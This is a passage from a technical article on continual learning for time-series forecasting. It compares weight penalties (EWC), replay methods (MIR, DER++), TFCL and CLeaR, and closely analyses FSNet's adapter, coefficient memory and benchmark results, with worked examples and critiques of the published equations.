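For regimes that last 1,000 steps, this is 0.013 per step, compared with unavoidable noise of 1. If they last only 50 steps, the learner never reaches either coefficient. Its estimate moves back and forth between about 0.29 and 0.41, and the excess error is about 0.06 per step. A constant estimate of 0.35 would do almost exactly as well. In an actual autoregression with noise variance 1, the inputs vary somewhat more, and the excess error for 50-step regimes is about 0.075 per step.

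Leaving aside gradient noise, storing both coefficients could save this learner at most these amounts, and only if it identified each regime immediately. The switching model of the previous section accumulates an excess of roughly 9 units before it identifies a regime. That excess is about the same for a jump of 0.5 as for the previous section's jump of 0.8, because a smaller jump adds less per step but takes longer to detect. With 1,000-step regimes, storing the coefficients therefore saves only 3 or 4 of the 12.6 units. Gradient noise would add about 5 units per regime to the learner's excess and none to that of a stored coefficient.

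A deep network may relearn much more slowly than a single weight, or surprisingly fast. French describes experiments by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have completely lost their old associations could often relearn them very quickly. Later work found that this did not always happen.

### Weight penalties

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets a network learn a new task but penalizes changes to the weights that mattered for an old one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, define the loss on task B, after training on task A, as

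$$\mathcal L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

Here $\theta^*_A$ is the set of weights at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight $i$, which measures how sharply the loss on A rises when that weight changes. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value in $\theta^*_A$, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more to task A.

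Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning new tasks properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and still did well on the earlier ones. In a replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

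In another experiment, the same ten Atari games returned several times in random order. The agent trained with EWC began to outperform the one trained without it when games that EWC had protected came back. This is direct evidence that remembering can help when old conditions recur, although EWC's penalty applied to a game only after at least 20 million frames of training on it.

The method relies on a large network having many good solutions for B, including one close to $\theta^*_A$. The one-weight forecaster has no such choice. If it learns 0.1 in regime A and then trains on regime B, where the coefficient is 0.6, the minimum of the EWC loss is at

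$$\hat\varphi=\frac{0.6+0.1\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

assuming equal importance in the two regimes. With $\lambda=1$ this is 0.35, which is wrong for both.

### Replay, MIR and DER++

Replay keeps a buffer $\mathcal M$ of past samples and trains on some of them along with the new one. For a forecaster $f_\theta$ with squared loss, the objective at step $t$ is

$$\lVert y_t-f_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{(x',y')\sim\mathcal M}\lVert y'-f_\theta(x')\rVert^2.$$

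Reservoir sampling is a common way to fill the buffer. Once the buffer is full, the $n$th sample of the stream enters with probability $|\mathcal M|/n$ and replaces a random stored sample. This gives every sample seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, even when the length of the stream is unknown.

Du proves that a large enough share of replay removes the first-order harm to an old phase if the current gradient conflicts with that phase's gradient but the average gradient of all past phases does not. In Du's experiment on pairs of digits, replay cut average forgetting from 35 points to 12, but it made almost no difference on electricity load.

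Replay works well when one network can fit both the old and the new samples. For the one-weight learner, replay has the same limitation as EWC. If each update draws equally on regimes A and B, the estimate settles at 0.35, with an excess squared error of 0.0625 per step in both regimes. Relearning adds only 0.013 per step when regimes last 1,000 steps, so the replay learner's excess error is about five times that of a learner that forgets, before counting gradient noise.

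Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) changes which samples the network replays. In Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, each round of training has four steps:

1. Compute the weights $\theta^v$ that would result from an ordinary gradient step on the new samples.
2. Draw a random set of candidates from the buffer.
3. Score each candidate by how much its loss would rise, $\ell(f_{\theta^v}(x),y)-\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.
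4. Return to the current weights $\theta$ and train on the new samples together with the highest-scoring candidates.

In tests on handwritten digits, the network received 10 new samples at a time and replayed 10 of 50 candidates. This gave higher accuracy and less forgetting than random replay. After real drift in a forecasting stream, however, the highest-scoring samples may be the ones that most contradict the new regime, and replaying them would slow adaptation.

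DER++ also stores what the network predicted when each sample entered the buffer. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced it for classification in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. With squared loss, the equivalent for a forecaster is

$$\lVert y_t-f_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal M}\lVert \hat y'-f_\theta(x')\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal M}\lVert y''-f_\theta(x'')\rVert^2,$$

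with a separate draw from the buffer for each average. The middle term is a distillation loss, which keeps the network's output for $x'$ close to the stored forecast $\hat y'$. The last term is ordinary replay, and it corrects for stored outputs that were poor to begin with, for example because the network had not yet adapted to a sudden shift. Buzzega and colleagues found that $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ gives stable results, and *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) still uses these weights for its DER++ baseline.

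In classification, the stored outputs also reflect similarities the network has learned between classes. A point forecast doesn't contain this information, but it may still be a less noisy target than the observed value if the model was accurate when it made the forecast.

Buzzega and colleagues compared these methods on 20 tasks with scrambled digits. Plain gradient descent ended with 41% average accuracy and an online version of EWC with 76%. Replay reached 72% with a buffer of 200 samples and 90% with 5,120, while DER++ reached 84% and 92% with the same buffers. On photographs that arrived two classes at a time, EWC was no better than plain gradient descent. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that importance weights computed early in training may become unreliable as the network changes.

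### Fast and slow learning

Complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995, explains how the brain might avoid catastrophic forgetting. In French's account, the neocortex slowly learns the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly without disturbing that structure, and later trains the neocortex.

French also describes an experiment on rats that resembles recurring drift. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They adapted to the return to 40 seconds no faster than to the first change, so having learned that delay before did not help them. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them rapidly.

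The theory has inspired two kinds of method. Replay buffers play the role of the hippocampus by storing individual samples, while other designs give the network separate fast and slow components. Pham and colleagues took the second approach with FSNet and compared it with several replay methods. Experiments are needed to show whether such designs lower forecast error.

### Without task boundaries

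EWC needs to know when a task ends, because that is when it computes the importance of each weight and sets the anchor $\theta^*$. MIR, DER++ and replay with reservoir sampling don't need task boundaries. To compare methods without boundaries, Buzzega and colleagues built a stream of digits that combined gradual and sudden drift. The digits rotated slowly, while the pair of classes shown changed abruptly, and each pair appeared three times. Plain gradient descent reached 19% accuracy. Depending on buffer size, replay reached 49% to 75% and DER++ 54% to 76%, with almost no difference between the two at the largest size.

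*Task-Free Continual Learning* (TFCL; Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018) uses the loss to determine when to consolidate. It tracks recent losses in a sliding window and detects a plateau when both their mean and variance fall below set thresholds. At each plateau, it updates the importance weights, which measure how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, and moves the anchor to the current weights. It checks for another plateau only after the mean loss has risen more than one standard deviation above the last plateau's mean. A small buffer keeps the samples with the highest losses, for training and for estimating importance.

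The method improved both face recognition from television series and a robot's collision avoidance. In forecasting, such a buffer could fill up with faulty readings and rare spikes, because they also have high losses.

All of these remedies handle continuous drift poorly if the current coefficient cannot be inferred from the window. In the first section's slow drift, the coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 8,000 steps. An EWC anchor that stays at 0.1, with $\lambda=1$ and equal importance, holds the estimate near 0.5 at the end, for an excess squared error of 0.16. A reservoir buffer contains samples from the whole rise, so their coefficients average 0.5, and replay with equal weight on old and new samples holds the estimate near 0.7, for an excess of 0.04. A simple tracker with a step size of 0.01 had an excess of only about 0.005.

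TFCL may not detect this drift. If its sliding window contains the squared errors of single forecasts with Gaussian noise of variance 1, those squared errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and drift has to raise the mean loss by about that much before TFCL registers a change. Even if the forecaster's coefficient stayed at 0.1 while the true coefficient rose to 0.9, the mean loss would increase by only 0.64.

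### CLeaR, an early test in forecasting

*CLeaR* (He and Sick, 2021) applies a weight penalty to a forecasting stream. It compares each forecast with the observed value, then puts samples with errors above a threshold in a novelty buffer and the rest in a familiarity buffer. Training starts when the novelty buffer is full, rather than at a task boundary. The network trains on the buffer's contents with Online-EWC, a version of EWC that keeps one running total of the importance weights and gradually discounts older updates. CLeaR then tests the network on the familiar samples, resets the threshold and empties both buffers.

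In the main test, networks predicted hourly power at ten European wind farms from weather forecasts. They trained on the first 1,000 samples, continued to update over the next 10,000, and then made forecasts for a final 1,000 without further updates. The table shows averages over the ten farms. The forgetting ratio is the relative increase in error on the first 1,000 samples, so a ratio of 1 means the error doubled.

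| Training | Mean squared error on the final 1,000 samples (×10⁻²) | Forgetting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 samples only | 4.12 | – |
| Updates by ordinary fine-tuning | 3.73 | 3.55 |
| Updates with Online-EWC | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| All 11,000 samples at once | 1.72 | – |

Online-EWC had a lower final error than fine-tuning on nine of the ten farms. On four farms, fine-tuning did worse than making no updates. Conditions favoured memory, since the stream was long enough for seasonal weather to return and the relation between wind and power probably changed little. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of remembering. Fine-tuning used early stopping and Online-EWC did not, and a weight penalty can also keep a network from overfitting a small buffer.

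Results on other regression tasks were less encouraging. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) cites a comparison on engineering design tasks in which EWC and Gradient Episodic Memory, which uses stored samples to constrain each update, did not transfer well from classification to regression.

He and Sick also ran 1,120 models on an artificial series with daily and yearly cycles. The models that forgot less did not tend to forecast better. Smaller novelty buffers filled sooner and triggered more updates, which tended to lower the prediction error but increase forgetting. Of the 174 models with a forgetting ratio above 0.1, 172 had a buffer of 1,000 samples or fewer.

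## How FSNet works

Quang Pham, Chenghao Liu, Doyen Sahoo and Steven Hoi released FSNet (Fast and Slow learning Network) as a preprint in February 2022 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. Liu and Hoi had earlier worked on the online ARIMA method. FSNet updates at every step and has no explicit drift detector. CLeaR, by contrast, trains only when its novelty buffer is full, and Pham and colleagues object that its errors after a drift can be arbitrarily high until then.

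FSNet pairs a slow learner with a fast one, following complementary learning systems theory. The slow learner is an ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent. The fast learner consists of a small adapter and a memory at each layer of that network.

### Predicting how an old pattern will continue

FSNet is designed for the task-free setting described in the first section, where the boundaries between stationary segments are unknown. The problem is ordinary online learning if the series has one segment and continual learning if it has two or more.

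Continual-learning benchmarks usually come from image collections, where each task has its own test set, so researchers can check whether the model still solves it. Pham and colleagues argue that this check makes little sense for time series, because old patterns may not return exactly. For example, a useful model uses last winter's electricity consumption to predict this winter's, on the assumption that the two will be similar. The aim is therefore to predict how an old pattern will evolve, and the model is scored only on the error it accumulates along the stream.

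FSNet's memory only needs to help the model learn faster when similar conditions return. This is less demanding than keeping its old forecasts intact, which is the goal of EWC and replay.

### One time step

FSNet's backbone is a temporal convolutional network. Its filters slide along the series and compute weighted sums of values at several time steps. The filters are dilated, meaning they skip some steps, so deeper layers can cover longer stretches of the look-back window. The backbone has ten hidden layers, each containing two convolutions with 64 filters each.

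Each convolutional layer $l$ has weights $\theta_l$ and keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of its recent gradients,

$$\hat g_l\leftarrow\gamma\,\hat g_l+(1-\gamma)\,g_l,\qquad\gamma=0.9,$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of the latest loss with respect to $\theta_l$. Averaging matters because single-sample gradients are so noisy. If successive gradients are independent, the average has about 5% of the variance of a single one. The price is delay: after an abrupt drift, it takes seven steps for the new gradients to make up more than half of the average.

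When a new look-back window arrives, the adapter $\Omega$, which has its own weights $\phi_l$, turns the average gradient into a vector of coefficients:

$$u_l=[\alpha_l;\beta_l]=\Omega(\hat g_l;\phi_l).$$

The network then scales the layer's weights by $\alpha_l$, applies the convolution, and scales the resulting features by $\beta_l$:

$$\tilde\theta_l=\alpha_l\odot\theta_l,\qquad h_l=\tilde\theta_l\circledast\tilde h_{l-1},\qquad\tilde h_l=\beta_l\odot h_l.$$

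Here $\circledast$ is convolution, $\tilde h_{l-1}$ is the output of the layer below, and $\odot$ multiplies all the numbers in each channel by that channel's coefficient. If $\alpha$ is 1.1 for a channel with weights 0.5 and −0.2, the forecast uses 0.55 and −0.22.

Every layer follows the same procedure, and a linear regressor turns the last layer's features into a forecast of all $H$ steps at once. FSNet then receives the true values and backpropagates the mean squared error. It takes gradient steps on the regressor, the backbone weights $\theta_l$ and the adapter weights $\phi_l$, and adds the new gradients to the running averages. For horizons longer than one step, updating right after the forecast uses target values that a live system would not yet have.

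A gradient step changes $\theta_l$ until later steps undo it, whereas the adapter recomputes its coefficients from the average gradient at every time step. The effect of a burst of large gradients on the coefficients therefore fades after about ten steps. The adapter can make a quick correction, but if the new regime lasts, the backbone has to learn the change as well.

### Why a gradient can guide the adjustment

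A layer's gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in that layer's weights. Pham and colleagues treat it as a measure of how much the layer contributes to the forecasting loss. They also cite earlier findings that shallow networks adapt faster than deep ones on streaming data. Previous methods therefore started with a shallow network and gradually added depth. FSNet instead adjusts each layer separately, so one layer can adapt before the others do.

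The link between gradient and scaling follows from the chain rule. For a group of weights $\theta_i$ that share one coefficient $\alpha$,

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\alpha}=\sum_i\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\tilde\theta_i}.$$

For the same weights of 0.5 and −0.2, with $\alpha=1$ and gradients of −0.4 and 0.1, the sum is −0.22, so raising $\alpha$ by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.022. An optimiser that moves each weight by 0.001 in the right direction lowers it by only 0.0005. One coefficient can therefore make a large change quickly, but it can't change the ratio between the two weights.

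The sum depends on both the weights and the gradients, but the adapter receives only the gradients, so it has to learn which coefficients suit which gradients. Because the forecast depends on the coefficients, the forecasting loss also has a gradient with respect to $\phi_l$, and each step trains the adapter to produce coefficients that would have lowered the latest loss. The adapter in effect learns an update rule for this particular network, and it has to keep learning as the backbone weights change.

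Mapping gradients directly to coefficients would require a very large matrix. For example, a layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters, each with three weights per channel, has 12,288 weights. If the layer needs 128 coefficients, the matrix would have about 1.6 million entries. FSNet uses chunking instead. It flattens the average gradient into a vector and cuts the vector into as many equal chunks as there are coefficients. It then maps each chunk to a hidden representation and then to one coefficient, using the same two matrices for every chunk. With chunks of 96 numbers and a hidden representation of size 64, the two matrices have only 6,208 entries in total.

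The published formulas for this mapping contain no constant term. Under these formulas, a layer whose average gradient was zero would get coefficients of zero, which would switch the layer off even though it needed no correction. A working adapter needs an offset that keeps the coefficients near a useful value, such as 1, when the gradients approach zero.

### A memory of coefficients

The adapter responds to the last few steps and keeps no separate record of earlier regimes. To keep such a record, each layer has an associative memory, a table $\mathcal M_l$ with 32 slots that FSNet searches by similarity. Each slot holds a vector of adaptation coefficients like $u_l$. Pham and colleagues store coefficients partly because privacy rules may prevent a forecaster from storing past data. They reason that the coefficients represent how the network adapted to a pattern, so retrieving them should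 help when the pattern returns.

A read starts from $\hat u_l$, a running average of the layer's recent coefficients, because a single step may not capture the whole event. It has three parts:

1. Compare the average with every slot: $r_l=\mathrm{softmax}(\mathcal M_l\hat u_l)$. The softmax turns the similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
2. Keep the two largest weights and set the rest to zero, which gives $r_l^{(2)}$.
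3. Add up the selected slots with those weights: $\tilde u_l=\sum_i r_l^{(2)}[i]\,\mathcal M_l[i]$.

Restricting the read to two slots keeps conflicting patterns apart. FSNet then blends the retrieved coefficients with the current ones,

$$u_l\leftarrow\tau u_l+(1-\tau)\tilde u_l,\qquad\tau=0.75,$$

so three quarters of the current coefficients remain. The write adds the recent average to the selected slots in proportion to their weights, and the normalisation keeps the stored values from growing without limit:

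$$\mathcal M_l\leftarrow\tau\mathcal M_l+(1-\tau)\,r_l^{(2)}\hat u_l^{\top},\qquad
\mathcal M_l\leftarrow\frac{\mathcal M_l}{\max(1,\lVert\mathcal M_l\rVert_2)}.$$

Consider a toy memory with three slots and two coefficients per slot. The recent average is $\hat u=(1.5,\,0.5)$ and the current coefficients are $u=(1.6,\,0.5)$.

| Slot | Stored coefficients | Similarity score | Softmax weight | After the write |
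|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.20) | 1.0 | 0.44 | (0.61, 0.20) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.6 | 0.29 | (0.26, 0.49) |
| 3 | (0.40, −0.20) | 0.5 | 0.27 | (0.30, −0.15) |

The read selects slots 1 and 2 and retrieves 0.44 × (0.60, 0.20) + 0.29 × (0.20, 0.60), or about (0.32, 0.26). Blending gives 0.75 × (1.6, 0.5) + 0.25 × (0.32, 0.26), or about (1.28, 0.44). The write keeps 75% of slot 1's old content and adds 0.25 × 0.44 × (1.5, 0.5). The norm of the new table is below 1, so normalisation does not change it. If the norm were 1.25, FSNet would divide every entry by 1.25.

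Slot 1 has its two coefficients in the same 3:1 ratio as the recent average, but the read still lowers the first coefficient by a fifth. One reason is that the cap on the norm keeps every stored vector short. The other is that the read drops the third weight without rescaling the remaining two, which add up to 0.73 instead of 1.

In a real layer the effect could be larger. A vector of 128 coefficients near 1 has a length of about 11, whereas the retrieved vector can't be longer than 1. Under the published equations, blending would shrink the coefficients to little more than 75% of their previous values, whatever the memory held.

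### When FSNet uses its memory

Reading and writing at every step would be slow and would fill the memory with noise. Each layer therefore keeps another gradient average, $\hat g'_l$, with a coefficient of $\gamma'=0.3$, and uses the memory only if

$$\cos(\hat g_l,\hat g'_l)=\frac{\hat g_l\cdot\hat g'_l}{\lVert\hat g_l\rVert\,\lVert\hat g'_l\rVert}<-\tau,$$

with the same $\tau=0.75$ as in the blend. The slow average spans about $1/(1-0.9)=10$ steps and the fast one about $1/(1-0.3)\approx1.4$. The condition holds when the newest gradients point in nearly the opposite direction to those of the preceding steps, which is the gradient conflict that marks interference. In Pham, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Systems and methods for online time series forecasting*, the patent on FSNet, the claims state the condition differently: the memory responds when the similarity is greater than a threshold.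 Without a minus sign somewhere in the definition, that would select moments when the gradients agree.

Suppose a layer's gradients have pointed in one direction for a long time and then reverse with the same strength. The fast average changes sign after one step and the slow average after seven, so the condition holds for six steps. If the new gradients are three times as strong, the slow average changes sign sooner and the condition holds for only two steps.

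Slow drift usually causes no such reversal. While a coefficient rises steadily and the forecaster lags behind it, the systematic part of the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Random variation is also unlikely to cause a reversal if the gradients have many independent components. Both averages include the newest gradients, so their cosine stays near 0.57 for long vectors of independent noise. Pham and colleagues accordingly suggest that slow changes may not trigger the memory and that the adapter handles them alone.

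The memory may also miss some abrupt drifts. Once a forecaster has learned a regime, its gradients are mostly noise around zero, with no steady direction to reverse. When the regime changes, the new gradients push both averages the same way, so their cosine rises instead of falling. The condition works better when the network is still learning one regime as another replaces it.

A memory trigger does not always mean that the regime has changed. Pham and colleagues plotted the memory's activity on S-Abrupt, a synthetic stream in which an autoregressive coefficient takes three values in turn and then repeats them. The memory was active regularly throughout the stream, mostly in the fourth and sixth convolutional layers and rarely in the deeper ones. They consider this an advantage over change-point detectors, which do not help learning between drifts.

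Noise could cause some of this activity. If a layer's gradients vary mainly along one line, the cosine is always close to 1 or −1. If those gradients are also independent and Gaussian, the two averages point in opposite directions at about 31% of steps. Such a layer would use its memory often even in a stationary stream.

The timing also affects which memory slots FSNet retrieves. The adapter computes its coefficients from the slow average, and the condition holds while that average still points in its old direction, so the query $\hat u_l$ reflects the adjustment the layer was making before the change. That adjustment is sensible to save, but it is less useful as a search key because it retrieves slots that resemble the regime that just ended, when the forecaster needs slots for the returning regime.

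FSNet checks the condition after the weight update, so it reads from memory in the next forward pass. The published pseudocode sets the trigger to true but never resets it, although the paper describes the interaction as sparse, which implies a reset. If the trigger is reset after each read, the retrieved coefficients affect one forecast and the weight update that follows it, because the next step computes new coefficients from the average gradient. A lasting benefit would then need repeated reads, or a weight update that was much better because it started from the retrieved coefficients.

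### Old coefficients on new weights

FSNet's memory protects coefficients, but gradient descent continues to overwrite the backbone they were meant to scale. Liu, Pham and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in a post for Salesforce, that FSNet overcomes catastrophic forgetting because its memory always lets it draw on earlier knowledge.

A forecaster with one backbone weight shows the problem. Suppose the correct coefficient in the first regime is 0.6, and the forecaster learns it as the product of a weight of $\theta=0.5$ and $\alpha=1.2$, then stores $\alpha$. In the next regime the correct coefficient is 0.1, which the forecaster reaches with $\theta=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$. When the first regime returns, the stored $\alpha$ gives only $1.2\times0.2=0.24$. Blending it with the current $\alpha$ gives 0.675, so the forecaster uses a coefficient of $0.675\times0.2=0.135$, which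 closes 7% of the gap between 0.1 and 0.6. If $\theta$ had stayed at 0.5, the stored $\alpha$ would have been exactly right, but blending would still have closed only 25% of the gap.

Stored coefficients should be most useful when the backbone has changed little since they were saved, either because the old regime returns soon or because the regimes differ mainly in the scale of the features they share. Freezing the backbone would keep the coefficients valid, but FSNet would then have no slow learner.

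The memory can also lose its contents. In the published write rule, the factor $\tau$ applies to the whole table, so each write also shrinks the unselected slots by a quarter, as happens to slot 3 in the toy example. After ten writes to other slots, a stored vector has less than 6% of its original size, and its similarity scores are correspondingly lower. If the memory is triggered regularly, it could lose what it stored about a regime well before that regime returns. An implementation could avoid this by decaying only the selected slots.

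Pham and colleagues acknowledge that in applications such as finance, the number of recurring patterns may exceed what the memory can hold, and FSNet would then suffer catastrophic forgetting. They also expect difficulty when drift affects only some variables, for example because sensors report at different rates. A change in one variable could trigger the memory and disturb learning for the others, since the variables share the layers and their coefficients.

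### Settings, size and speed

Pham and colleagues use the first 25% of each series as a warm-up phase to compute the mean and standard deviation for normalising the data. They note that these statistics become unreliable after a drift. In the online phase, FSNet trains on one sample at a time with the AdamW optimiser and a look-back window of 60 steps. The learning rate is 0.003 for the datasets of road traffic and of 321 customers' electricity consumption, and 0.001 for the others.

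They chose $\gamma$, $\gamma'$ and $\tau$ by a grid search on one dataset, ETTh2, which contains hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, and used the same values everywhere. The results don't seem very sensitive to this choice. Across four combinations, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 or 0.99, $\gamma'$ at 0.3 or 0.4 and $\tau$ between 0.7 and 0.8, the mean squared error on ETTh2 at a horizon of 48 varied by less than 2%. However, raising $\tau$ makes reads rarer, reduces the influence of each read and slows the decay of the slots, so varying $\tau$ can't separate these effects.

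The code that Pham and colleagues released includes FSNet and two reduced versions of it. One lacks the memory, and the other, called "naive", also lacks the adapter and trains the coefficients directly by gradient descent. The code also includes replay, DER++ and plain online training with a backbone of normal or enlarged size. The paper compares the methods using roughly the same total budget of stored numbers for each. The counts below are for ETTh2 with a horizon of 24.

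| Component | FSNet | Replay | Enlarged backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 1,041,288 | 1,041,288 | 3,667,208 |
| Adapters | 733,334 | – | – |
| Gradient averages | 614,400 | – | – |
| Associative memory | 1,130,496 | – | – |
| Stored samples | – | 2,822,400 | – |
| Total | 3,519,518 | 3,863,688 | 3,667,208 |

Gradient descent trains only half of FSNet's parameters, those in the backbone and the adapters. The associative memory is larger than the paper's formulas suggest. With 20 layers, 32 slots per layer and 128 coefficients per slot, it would need 81,920 numbers, about a fourteenth of the reported figure. The implementation must use more coefficients per layer or more slots than the paper describes, or count them differently.

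With the same memory budget as FSNet, a replay buffer can hold 4,800 samples from ETTh2, or 200 days of hourly windows. ETTh2 has seven variables, so each sample, with 60 input steps and 24 target steps, takes up 588 numbers. Longer windows or more variables favour FSNet, because they increase the size of each stored sample but not the space needed for FSNet's stored coefficients.

FSNet is slower than replay. On ETTh2 with a one-step horizon, it processed 28 samples per second, compared with 46 for replay, 45 for DER++, 29 for TFCL and 22 for MIR. FSNet therefore takes about 36 milliseconds per sample and replay about 22. The difference hardly matters for hourly load data but could matter for a system that monitors thousands of series at once.

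## What FSNet's experiments show under abrupt and gradual drift

Pham and colleagues tested FSNet on five real datasets and two synthetic streams with recurring regimes. FSNet usually had a lower cumulative error than replay or a plain online network. However, a constant forecast would probably have matched or beaten FSNet on the synthetic stream with abrupt drift, so the results are weak evidence that remembering old regimes helped.

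### Results on real data

ETTh2 contains two years of hourly oil temperature and load readings from an electricity transformer, and ETTm1 contains similar readings at 15-minute intervals. ECL covers the electricity consumption of 321 customers, and Traffic covers road occupancy on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. WTH contains 11 hourly weather variables from nearly 1,600 places in the United States.

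The warm-up used the first 25% of each series, and the online phase used the remaining 75%. Horizons were 1, 24 and 48 steps, except on Traffic and the synthetic streams, which used only 1 and 24. All methods had roughly the same memory budget. The table gives a selection of the mean squared errors, each averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | H | FSNet | Replay | DER++ | Plain online network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
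| ETTh2 | 1 | 0.466 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| ETTh2 | 24 | 0.687 | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| ETTh2 | 48 | 0.846 | 1.136 | 1.157 | 1.183 |
| ETTm1 | 24 | 0.115 | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.258 |
| ECL | 1 | 3.143 | 2.579 | 2.657 | 3.309 |
| ECL | 24 | 6.051 | 9.327 | 8.996 | 11.339 |
| Traffic | 24 | 0.362 | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.452 |
| WTH | 1 | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.206 |
| WTH | 24 | 0.188 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.308 |

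FSNet had the lowest mean squared error in 12 of the 14 combinations of real dataset and forecast horizon, but its lead depended strongly on the horizon. At one step, its error was 7% lower than the best rival's on WTH, 4% lower on ETTh2 and about equal on Traffic. DER++ did slightly better than FSNet on ETTm1, and all three of the main replay methods did clearly better on ECL. At 24 steps, FSNet's error was lower than the best rival's by between 6% (on Traffic) and 40% (on ETTm1).

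The one-step scores are more reliable evidence, because in the 24- and 48-step forecasts every method trained on future values that would not yet have been observed. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025) call this information leakage in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*.

Errors on ECL are high partly because the data are scaled by warm-up statistics. If a customer's consumption barely varied during the warm-up period, later scaled errors for that customer can be enormous. Pham and colleagues note that the dataset has missing values and large differences in magnitude. At 48 steps, FSNet's mean squared error on ECL was 22% lower than that of DER++, but its mean absolute error was about 1% higher, so its advantage came from avoiding a few very large errors.

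The comparison included no frozen model and no persistence or seasonal-naive forecast, so it ranks methods of updating but does not show that updating was worthwhile. The real datasets also have no known change points, so it is hard to attribute FSNet's lead to any particular kind of drift.

Pham and colleagues also added a replay buffer to FSNet, which lowered its error on ETTh2 from 0.466 to 0.434 at one step and from 0.687 to 0.650 at 24 steps. The stored coefficients therefore did not fully replace stored samples, although the benefit may have come from training on small batches. The reported gains on Traffic are larger, but they are measured against FSNet errors of 0.321 and 0.421, which match an earlier version of the paper. The corresponding errors in the main results are lower, at 0.288 and 0.362.

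### The two synthetic streams

Both synthetic streams are first-order autoregressions with a different coefficient $\varphi$ in each regime. S-Abrupt has 6,000 steps. Its coefficient is 0.1, then 0.4, then 0.6, for 1,000 steps each, and the sequence then repeats. Each change takes a single step. The main text of the paper gives the fifth coefficient as 0.3, but the formula in the appendix gives 0.4.

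S-Gradual has 5,000 steps and goes through the same three coefficients twice. Between regimes, it has blocks of 200 steps in which each value is the average of two autoregressive processes:

| Steps | Process |
|---|---|
| 1–800 | 0.1 |
| 801–1,000 | average of 0.1 and 0.4 |
| 1,001–1,600 | 0.4 |
| 1,601–1,800 | average of 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 1,801–2,400 | 0.6 |
| 2,401–2,600 | average of 0.6 and 0.1 |
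| 2,601–3,200 | 0.1 |
| 3,201–3,400 | average of 0.1 and 0.4 |
| 3,401–4,000 | 0.4 |
| 4,001–4,200 | average of 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4,201–5,000 | 0.6 |

Each transition in S-Gradual consists of two abrupt changes, one into a block that averages the old and new processes and one out of it, so no coefficient changes continuously. In the transition from 0.1 to 0.4, if the two processes have independent noise, the coefficient that best forecasts the next value from the latest value alone jumps from 0.1 to 0.26 and then to 0.4.

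Averaging independent processes also lowers the variance of the series. With a noise variance of 1, the variance falls from 1.01 to 0.55 when that block begins and rises to 1.19 when it ends. A network would then face sudden changes in volatility even though the stream is meant to represent gradual drift. The variance changes much less if the two processes share noise, but the published formula does not specify whether they do.

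FSNet's one-step error rose from 1.391 on S-Abrupt to 1.760 on S-Gradual. Replay's error rose from 2.372 to 2.476, and the plain network's from 2.668 to 2.927. FSNet's 27% increase was the largest of any method in relative terms, even though its adapter is supposed to handle slow changes without help from the memory. Pham and colleagues attribute the higher errors on S-Gradual to the lack of clear task boundaries, but S-Gradual is also shorter, with a shorter warm-up and mostly shorter regimes, so the networks had less data to learn from.

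### Removing the memory and the adapter

Pham and colleagues measured how much FSNet's parts contribute by testing its two reduced versions, one without the memory and the "naive" one, which also lacks the adapter. They also tried a larger memory, with 128 slots per layer instead of 32. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Stream | H | 128 slots | FSNet (32 slots) | No memory | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
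| ETTh2 | 24 | 0.616 | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.860 |
| ETTh2 | 48 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.924 | 0.973 |
| Traffic | 1 | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.294 | 0.330 |
| Traffic | 24 | 0.358 | 0.362 | 0.355 | 0.463 |
| S-Abrupt | 1 | 1.388 | 1.391 | 1.734 | 3.318 |
| S-Abrupt | 24 | 1.213 | 1.299 | 1.390 | 3.727 |
| S-Gradual | 1 | 1.758 | 1.760 | 1.734 | 3.318 |
| S-Gradual | 24 | 1.293 | 1.299 | 1.415 | 3.748 |

The adapter accounts for most of the improvement. On S-Abrupt at 24 steps, removing the memory raises the error from 1.299 to 1.390, and removing the adapter as well raises it to 3.727. Removing the memory makes almost no difference on Traffic. On ETTh2, it makes no difference at 24 steps but raises the error from 0.846 to 0.924 at 48 steps. Pham and colleagues conclude that the memory helps when drifts are sudden, as they are on S-Abrupt and may be on ETTh2. They suggest that Traffic causes little interference.

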